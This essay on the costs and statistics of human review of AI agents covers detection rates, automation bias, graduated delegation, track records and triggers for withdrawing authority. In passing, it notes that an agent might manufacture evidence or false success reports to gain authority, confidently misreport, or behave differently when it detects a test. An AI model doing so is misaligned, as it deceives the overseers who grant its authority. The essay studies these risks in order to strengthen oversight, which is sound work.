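Suppose 0.5% of an agent's actions are wrong, each wrong one does 2,000 dollars of harm, and a review costs 4 dollars. Without review, the expected loss is 10 dollars per action, so a reviewer must detect 40% of errors for the organisation to break even. A reviewer who detects 60% saves 6 dollars per action, a net gain of 2 dollars, while one who detects 30% saves only 3 dollars, a net loss of 1 dollar.

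Applying the measured detection rates to this example gives very different answers:

| Who reviewed, and how | Detection rate | Saving per review | Worth 4 dollars? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, with the effect stated | 75.8% | $7.58 | Yes |
| Yan's participants, approving every action | 59.6% | $5.96 | Yes |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, with a short description | 45.0% | $4.50 | Just |
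| Yan's participants, asked under their own rules | 33.2% | $3.32 | No |
| Anthropic's testers, over all sessions | 13.6% | $1.36 | No |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | About 5% | $0.50 | No |

The higher detection rates probably overstate how well people would do in ordinary work. Half of the actions people reviewed in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, as were 7 of the 18 in Yan's, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Anthropic's test, which had a single dangerous command among many routine ones, is closer to most approval work.

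The rule also leaves out good actions that a reviewer wrongly refuses. If $f$ is the share of good actions refused and $B$ the cost of each refusal, the review pays only when

$$p \times H \times d > c + (1-p) \times f \times B.$$

Refusals of harmless actions can matter because harmless actions are much more common than harmful ones. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 8.3% of harmless actions when given the short description. If each refusal costs 20 dollars in delay and lost business, that adds about 1.66 dollars per review, and the review then costs more than it saves. When the description stated the action's effect, the volunteers refused more harmless actions, which adds 2.82 dollars per review, but they also detected enough additional harmful actions to keep the review worthwhile.

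Reviewing the shop's ordinary refunds costs more than it saves, however good the reviewer is. If 1% of refunds are wrong and the average refund is 40 dollars, catching every error would save 40 cents per refund, while three minutes of an employee's time at 20 dollars an hour costs a dollar. Reviewing refusals can be worth the cost. If one in ten is wrong and costs a customer 40 dollars, the expected harm is 4 dollars per refusal, so review is worthwhile if the employee catches more than a quarter of the mistakes. This assumes the shop counts the customer's loss as its own.

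Even a worthwhile review can leave too much risk. If an error could do a million dollars of harm and the error rate is 0.5%, the expected loss is 5,000 dollars per action. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would save 3,000 dollars of that, leaving an expected loss of 2,000 dollars. An enforced limit is better in such cases. In the original example, capping the harm at 200 dollars would save 9 dollars per action without any review.

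The detection rate also depends on how many reviews the organisation requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and compares a system that requests review of five actions a day with one that requests review of 500. Suppose the reviewer detects 60% of errors in the short queue and 5% in the long one. Even if the long queue contains every dangerous action, the reviewer will catch more of them with the short queue if it includes more than about one in twelve.

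An attacker can also exploit a tired reviewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. In the shop, someone could submit dozens of plausible large claims before a false one. Limiting the number of claims per customer would help more than asking the employee to pay closer attention.

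### Detecting automation bias

Besides fatigue, people approve bad actions because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. An employee with plenty of time may approve a wrong refund because the agent recommended it and its recommendations are usually right.

Reviewers may miss defects without realising it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people work through programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed the available checks, and sometimes passed them despite a defect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when they were highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem. An organisation therefore learns little about whether reviewers are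 catching defects by asking if they are paying attention or seeing that they are busy.

Override rates, the share of the agent's proposals that reviewers reject or change, provide some evidence of whether review works. If past audits suggest that 5% of proposals are wrong and an employee overrides almost none, the employee is probably missing errors. But a higher rate doesn't prove that an employee is catching them. An employee who catches 60% of the errors and rejects nothing else overrides 3% of proposals, the same rate as one who rejects 3% at random and catches only about 3% of the errors. The shop therefore has to check whether the overrides were correct.

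Response times can reveal decisions that were too fast to involve any checking. If reading a complaint and looking at the photo takes at least 20 seconds, an employee who approves a claim after three seconds can't have done both. Spending no longer on an unusual claim than on a routine one is also suspicious, as is getting steadily faster during the day while overriding less. But practice can explain some of the speed, and a long response time may only mean that the employee took a break. Dissanayake and colleagues likewise caution that the same behaviour can reflect different mental processes. Employees who know that the shop measures their times may also wait before clicking.

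Planting wrong refunds, as suggested earlier for the daily samples, can also separate automation bias from ordinary mistakes. The shop could plant 40 false claims and randomly hide the agent's recommendation on half of them. If the employee caught 14 of 20 without the recommendation and 8 of 20 with it, the employee would probably be checking less carefully when shown the recommendation. With so few cases, the true difference in catch rates could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 60 percentage points.

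If the test does show a bias, the shop could have the employee record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. It could also make silent errors visible by using a program that compares each claim with the order history and displays a warning when the customer has already received a refund for the same lamp. The employee then has a specific discrepancy to resolve, much like the failed checks that Dissanayake and colleagues' participants found easy to notice.

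## Raising and withdrawing authority as evidence accumulates

The shop's delegation tiers rest on estimates, such as an error rate of 1% for refunds. Until the agent has handled real complaints, nobody knows whether those estimates are right. The shop can therefore use graduated delegation. It starts the agent with little authority, checks its work on this task, and widens its authority if the results are good enough. It keeps checking and narrows the authority if the results get worse or stop being relevant.

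The agent might begin by drafting every refund for an employee to approve. Later it could pay refunds of up to 20 dollars without approval, then up to 50, and finally up to 100. Each kind of action needs its own progression, because a good record on refunds is weak evidence of how well the agent will write free-form emails. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* likewise argues against a single trust score. A trading agent might earn permission to place small orders in widely traded shares but not to trade with borrowed money.

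*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), a theory of permissions for agents that change over time, proposes rules that make authority harder to raise than to lower. The user sets a fixed ceiling, which only a new grant from the user can raise, whatever the agent's track record. Below the ceiling, the system can always lower the agent's authority but needs specified evidence to raise it. If the shop's ceiling for refunds is 100 dollars, the agent needs a new grant to pay 500 dollars, even after a year of perfect refunds.

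The paper treats the evidence requirement as a way to make agents more reliable, not as a security control, because it fails if the agent can manufacture the evidence. A shop that promoted its agent based on the agent's own reports of successful refunds would reward false reports. A fraudster could also manufacture evidence by submitting dozens of small, genuine-looking claims to help the agent reach the 100-dollar stage, and only the ceiling would then limit the loss.

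### What should count as evidence

Evidence for widening an agent's authority should meet five conditions:

- It comes from the same task, with a similar mix of easy and hard cases.
- It comes from the model, tools and instructions now in use.
- Someone has checked the outcomes against records that the agent didn't write.
- It describes the agent's work before anyone corrected it.
- It includes the failures and the cases that the agent passed to a person.

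Benchmark scores usually fail the first condition. An absence of complaints fails the third, since customers rarely report overpayments.

Results from a safe test environment support only some conclusions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* gives the example of paper trading, in which an agent trades with imaginary money. Success there can show that the agent respects its limits, but not how it copes when its own orders move the price or a broker's system fails. According to the same work, an agent that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each, so even genuine and recent results may mislead.

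### How much a clean record shows

Suppose an employee checks 300 of the agent's refunds and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1% and the cases were independent, the probability of finding no errors would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%. So at 95% confidence, the error rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean 100 wrong refunds a month.

The general form is the rule of three. After $n$ independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate that the record allows at 95% confidence is the $p$ for which

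$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed without an error | Time at 30 checks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 10 days |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 100 days |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1,000 days |

The shop can tolerate some errors in small refunds. A review costs a dollar and a refund costs 40 dollars, so even a perfect reviewer saves money only if more than 2.5% of refunds are wrong. If the shop checks 310 refunds and finds no more than three errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2.5%. Checking that many takes less than two weeks.

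For the calculation to hold, the shop has to fix the number of checks beforehand and count every failure. If it restarts the count after every error, an agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong will still produce a clean run of 300 after about 1,900 refunds on average. The cases also have to be independent, and 300 complaints about one faulty batch of lamps are closer to a single trial.

Success on easy cases is weak evidence of success on hard ones. Suppose 2% of claims involve a real dispute about who broke the lamp, and the agent gets 30% of these wrong and everything else right. A sample of 300 claims would contain about six disputes and have a 16% chance of containing no errors. The shop could learn much more by testing the agent on 300 disputes from its archive.

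Rare severe errors are even harder to rule out with a track record. Suppose one free-form email in 10,000 makes a promise or disclosure that costs the shop 50,000 dollars. The average cost is 5 dollars per email, far more than the 40 cents per refund that ordinary errors cost. To rule out that error rate, the shop would need 30,000 emails without such an error, which would take more than four years at about 20 emails a day. The provider will almost certainly have replaced the model by then. A track record can't justify unsupervised authority over actions of this kind, so the shop has to limit the harm in some other way.

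### Competence before correction

A shop that reviews its agent's work sees two success rates, one before the reviewer's corrections and one after. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, a mathematical theory of how to allocate review, argues that authority must rest on the rate before correction. If $\sigma_{\text{raw}}$ is the share of outputs that are right before review and the reviewer catches a share $c$ of the errors, the share that are right afterwards is

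$$\sigma_{\text{corr}} = \sigma_{\text{raw}} + (1-\sigma_{\text{raw}})\,c.$$

In Azevedo's example, an agent with a measured success rate of 66.7% and a reviewer who catches 70% of errors together reach 90%. Anyone who saw only the final results would think the agent 35% more competent than measured, an effect Azevedo calls masking. The 66.7% is a conservative estimate, because the agent's true rate is 80% and old evidence decays towards zero in the model.

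A diligent reviewer can even make a poor agent look better than a good one. Suppose the shop tries two agents on its 333 daily refunds, each with a different reviewer:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before correction | 95% | 70% |
| Share of errors the reviewer catches | 20% | 90% |
| Right after correction | 96% | 97% |
| Wrong refunds a day with review | 13 | 10 |
| Wrong refunds a day without review | 17 | 100 |

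If the shop looked only at the refunds customers received, it would promote agent B and remove the reviewer, and errors reaching customers would rise tenfold. Review also hides declines in the agent's own performance. If agent B's success rate before review fell from 70% to 60%, the rate after correction would fall only from 97% to 96%.

The same model gives the share of outputs that someone must review to reach a target success rate $p_{\min}$:

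$$\frac{p_{\min} - \sigma_{\text{raw}}}{(1-\sigma_{\text{raw}})\,c}.$$

To reach a target of 95%, agent B needs 93% of its refunds reviewed. Checking a sample of 30 a day, as in the shop's Tier 2, would leave it at about 72%. If the formula gives more than 100%, that reviewer could not meet the target even by checking everything, and Azevedo would not delegate the task without a better agent, a better reviewer or a different division of the work.

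The theory's main result concerns how to spread delegated work across kinds of task. It minimises the total burden of governing the work, subject to a quality target. The cost of each share of work rises with its square, and with a statistical weight that is largest where success is nearly certain or nearly impossible. Below whatever maximum the organisation has set for a task, the best allocation is proportional to

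$$\sigma_{\text{raw}}\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{raw}}(1-\sigma_{\text{raw}})},$$

which peaks at a success rate of 75%. A task that the agent gets right 99% of the time receives less than a third as much as one at the peak. Azevedo's reasoning is that review achieves most where the agent is moderately competent. Reviewers find few errors in very reliable work, and very unreliable work needs redoing anyway.

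This is plausible advice on where to put reviewers, but it would be an odd rule for how much authority to grant, because it gives an agent less to do as the agent approaches perfection. The allocation peaks only because of the statistical weight. Without that weight, it would rise with competence. The formula also leaves out harm, so it counts a wrong refund the same as a disclosed address.

The evidence for the theory comes from simulations built on its own assumptions and from a reconstructed software workflow of 2,400 items. In the simulations, a policy that used only corrected results granted 36% too much authority. Azevedo calls the validation synthetic and lists simplifications such as a reviewer whose catch rate never changes. The advice to record the agent's work before correction follows from the arithmetic and doesn't depend on the simulations.

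### Adjusting authority to changing beliefs

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, treats delegation as a decision that an organisation repeats as its information changes. The organisation has a recommendation from the AI and another from a method it has already validated, and acts on a weighted average:

$$u = \alpha\,u_{\text{AI}} + (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{ref}}.$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the AI's authority, from 0 to 1. If the AI proposes a refund of 100 dollars, the shop's standard rule gives 40 dollars, and $\alpha$ is 0.25, the customer gets $0.25 \times 100 + 0.75 \times 40 = 55$ dollars. Averaging works for amounts, such as the share of a fund to invest in bonds, but not for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to delete a database.

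The organisation chooses its policy for setting $\alpha$ to maximise the total over time, with later periods counting for less, of

$$\text{expected return} - \lambda_1 \text{Risk} - \lambda_2\,\alpha\,\text{BaR} - \lambda_3 \lVert u - u_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2 - \lambda_4 \text{Cost}.$$

The penalties cover operational risk, uncertainty, departures from the validated method and the cost of intervening. The $\lambda$ values reflect how cautious the organisation is. BaR stands for Belief-at-Risk, and its penalty is multiplied by $\alpha$ because uncertainty does no harm here if the AI has no authority.

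The beliefs concern some hidden condition, such as whether the shop is facing a wave of organised fraud. The organisation predicts each condition's probability from its previous beliefs, then updates the prediction with evidence from the AI using Bayes' rule. If the predicted probability of a fraud wave is 10% and the evidence favours one by six to one, the belief rises to 40%. Belief-at-Risk is then

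$$\text{BaR} = H(1+D)C,$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty of the belief on a scale from 0 to 1, $D$ measures how far the belief has just moved, and $C$ is the expected loss. Suppose a fraud wave would cost the shop 10,000 dollars:

| Belief in a fraud wave | $H$ | $D$ | $C$, in thousands of dollars | BaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 10% | 0.47 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Just risen from 10% to 40% | 0.97 | 0.31 | 4 | 5.1 |
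| Steady at 99% | 0.08 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.8 |

The penalty rises sharply when the shop's belief about fraud jumps, which is sensible. But it falls again once the shop is nearly certain of fraud, so the shop would have to rely on the separate penalty for operational risk to restrain the agent. The AI also supplies the evidence for the update, so an AI that wrongly but confidently reports no fraud makes its own authority look safe. Dixon also tracks the AI's past reliability, but that helps only after errors have been discovered.

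The AI's stated confidence doesn't enter the objective, so changing it alone leaves $\alpha$ unchanged. Dixon's tests found exactly that, as the formula guarantees. The simulations of investment returns are more informative. They compare the policy with the validated method alone and the AI alone, averaged over 500 runs for each quality of AI:

| Quality of the AI | Annual growth, validated method alone | AI alone | Dixon's policy |
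|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The policy avoids most of the damage from a bad or fragile AI but gives up much of the gain from a good one. Dixon also compared it with five simpler rules, such as a fixed weight or a confidence threshold. The policy scored best for three of the four qualities of AI. When the AI was persistently poor, a rule that shrinks quickly towards the validated method scored slightly better. The scoring favours the policy because it rewards the kind of caution the policy is designed to produce. On risk-adjusted returns, the policy only tied for first with the confidence threshold.

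Dixon got a less encouraging result from a replay of historical market data, in which he degraded stored AI outputs and then restored their quality step by step. The AI's average authority rose from 26% to 76%, as intended, but the risk-adjusted return of the governed portfolio fell from 1.54 to −0.08. The policy evidently responded to its measure of evidence quality, but higher scores on that measure didn't lead to better decisions. None of these tests involved an AI working in a live organisation.

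### Permission that lapses with its evidence

A track record can remain accurate and stop being relevant. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* builds its whole design on this distinction. Evidence $e$ counts at time $t$ only if

$$\text{Valid}(e,t) \wedge \text{Applicable}(e, X_t),$$

where $X_t$ describes the current state of the agent and its surroundings. The evidence that passes supports claims, such as "this agent trades safely without supervision". A policy then converts the supported claims into permissions, always within a ceiling that a person has set. If a claim loses its support, the permissions that depend on it shrink, even if nobody has changed the agent or revoked anything.

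The shop might have checked 310 of the agent's refunds, all for lamps. If it starts selling sofas, that record still applies to lamps but doesn't cover sofas, where the sums are larger and customers can't easily post the item back. The agent could go on refunding lamps while an employee approves every sofa refund.

A test of the design used a trading agent connected to a simulated broker. The agent could place orders of up to 10,000 dollars on its own, under a ceiling of 30,000. When the market entered conditions that the evidence didn't cover, the system cut the limit to 1,000 dollars and allowed the agent only to propose orders. It restored the earlier authority when normal conditions returned. Given the same evidence and the same change, a more risk-tolerant policy kept live trading and set the limit at 5,000 dollars, so how much to delegate depends on risk tolerance as well as evidence.

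An order approved before the agent's authority was cut might still be waiting in a queue. The system gives each version of the agent's authority a number, called an epoch, and attaches it to every approval. In the test, it rejected an order approved under an old epoch before the order reached the broker. Changing a dashboard's colour theme, on which no evidence depended, did not change the authority or the epoch.

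These tests fed the changes directly to the software, so they show that it responds correctly to reported changes, but not that it would detect changes itself. The old authority stays in place if a change goes unobserved or affects a dependency that nobody listed. The tests covered reducing and restoring authority, but not raising a new agent's authority in stages. An attacker might also create alarming evidence to shut down a useful agent.

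### Triggers for withdrawal

The shop can decide in advance which events will narrow the agent's authority, instead of debating each one as it happens. The expiry date in its records covers the case where no such event occurs and nobody reviews the agent's authority.

| Trigger | Why the old evidence no longer suffices | What the shop might do |
|---|---|---|
| The provider updates the model | The record describes a different model | Return to drafts until the new model passes the same checks |
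| Someone adds a tool | The record includes none of the new actions | Block the tool until the shop has rated it, and keep the rest |
| The work drifts, as with new products or a holiday rush | The record comes from a different mix of cases | Require approval for the new kind of case |
| Sampled errors increase | Current results contradict the record | Cut the limit on refunds |
| An incident occurs | It reveals a failure that the record missed | Pause that kind of action and investigate |
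| Monitoring fails | New errors would go unseen | Lower the daily total until monitoring works |

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* describes three responses when an agent has changed by learning. The organisation can suspend consequential actions until it has new evidence, keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies, or keep all permissions if the earlier tests explicitly covered that kind of change. Suspension is much less disruptive for a shop that saves its 310 checked cases, because it can rerun them on a new model in an afternoon.

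The shop needs a threshold for deciding when a rising error rate justifies cutting the agent's limit. It checks 30 refunds a day, so it could cut the limit whenever it finds five or more errors among the 150 refunds checked in five days. An agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong would reach this threshold in about 2% of five-day periods, and one that gets 5% wrong would reach it in about 87%.

The threshold for restoring authority should be stricter than the one for withdrawing it. If the shop restored the limit as soon as a period had fewer than five errors, an agent with a 3% error rate would cross that threshold in almost half of all periods, and its limit would keep moving up and down. Requiring another 310 checks with no more than three errors would prevent most of this. Engineers call this gap between thresholds hysteresis. The shop loses some useful work when an agent was merely unlucky,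 but wrongly restoring authority usually does more harm than waiting two weeks.

Gradual decline also limits how long the shop can go between thorough reviews. In Azevedo's model, the time until quality falls below the target is roughly the remaining margin divided by the rate of decline. If an agent gets 97% of refunds right and loses half a percentage point a month, it will reach a target of 95% in about four months. The estimate was about 20% too long in Azevedo's simulations, so the shop should review the agent earlier.

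### Pressure to delegate more

An agent's authority can also grow without any new evidence. Bara identifies an adoption paradox, in which oversight becomes harder to justify as AI becomes more capable, but its absence becomes more dangerous. Under delivery pressure, teams resist extra checking most when the AI appears to be working well. The savings from dropping a review appear immediately, while the errors it would have caught may take months to surface.

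Review records can be misleading because, as Bara warns, people who leave a task to AI gradually lose the skill to check it. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its cases wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, so the reviewer corrects 8% of cases. If the reviewer is out of practice a year later and catches only 40%, corrections fall to 4%. The agent still gets 10% of cases wrong, but its error rate seems to have halved, and a manager might remove the review for that reason. The shop can guard against this by having a second person check a sample independently. Bara also cites a recommendation for "manual days", on which people work without AI to keep their skills.

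A simple safeguard is to let anyone lower the agent's authority immediately, but to raise it only with new evidence and approval from someone who doesn't gain from the savings. A backlog of complaints would then justify hiring help or accepting a delay, but not a higher limit.

Delegating too little also has drawbacks. If the shop never moved past the first stage, an employee would still have to approve every refund. The shop should raise the limit when the evidence meets the standard it set beforehand.

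### Responsibility when the limits keep changing

Frequent changes to an agent's authority can leave people unsure who is responsible for what. If the agent's refund limit was $100 on Monday, $20 on Wednesday and $50 on Friday, an employee may assume that the agent handled a claim that was waiting for approval. After a wrong refund, the shop may be unable to tell which limit applied and who set it.

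The objection is strongest against continuous adjustment. When a customer receives 55 dollars under Dixon's policy because the AI's weight was 0.25, that amount matches neither the agent's proposal nor the standard rule, and no employee chose it. Dixon restricts the policy to a finite set of levels to keep it interpretable, and the organisation still sets the penalties, but an employee would find it hard to explain the payment to the customer.

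The objection is weaker when authority moves between a few fixed stages. The shop can record the stage with every refund, much as the trading system attaches an epoch to each approval, and name one person who may move the agent up. That person can consider increases at a monthly review. Reductions have to happen sooner, but the shop can base them on published triggers and immediately notify the staff who take over the work.

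Those staff also need the time to do it. If cutting the limit to 20 dollars sent half of the 333 daily refunds to an employee, reviewing them at three minutes each would take more than eight hours a day. A shop with nobody to spare would either delay the refunds or approve them without checking, so it should decide who will cover the work before it gives the agent the higher limit.
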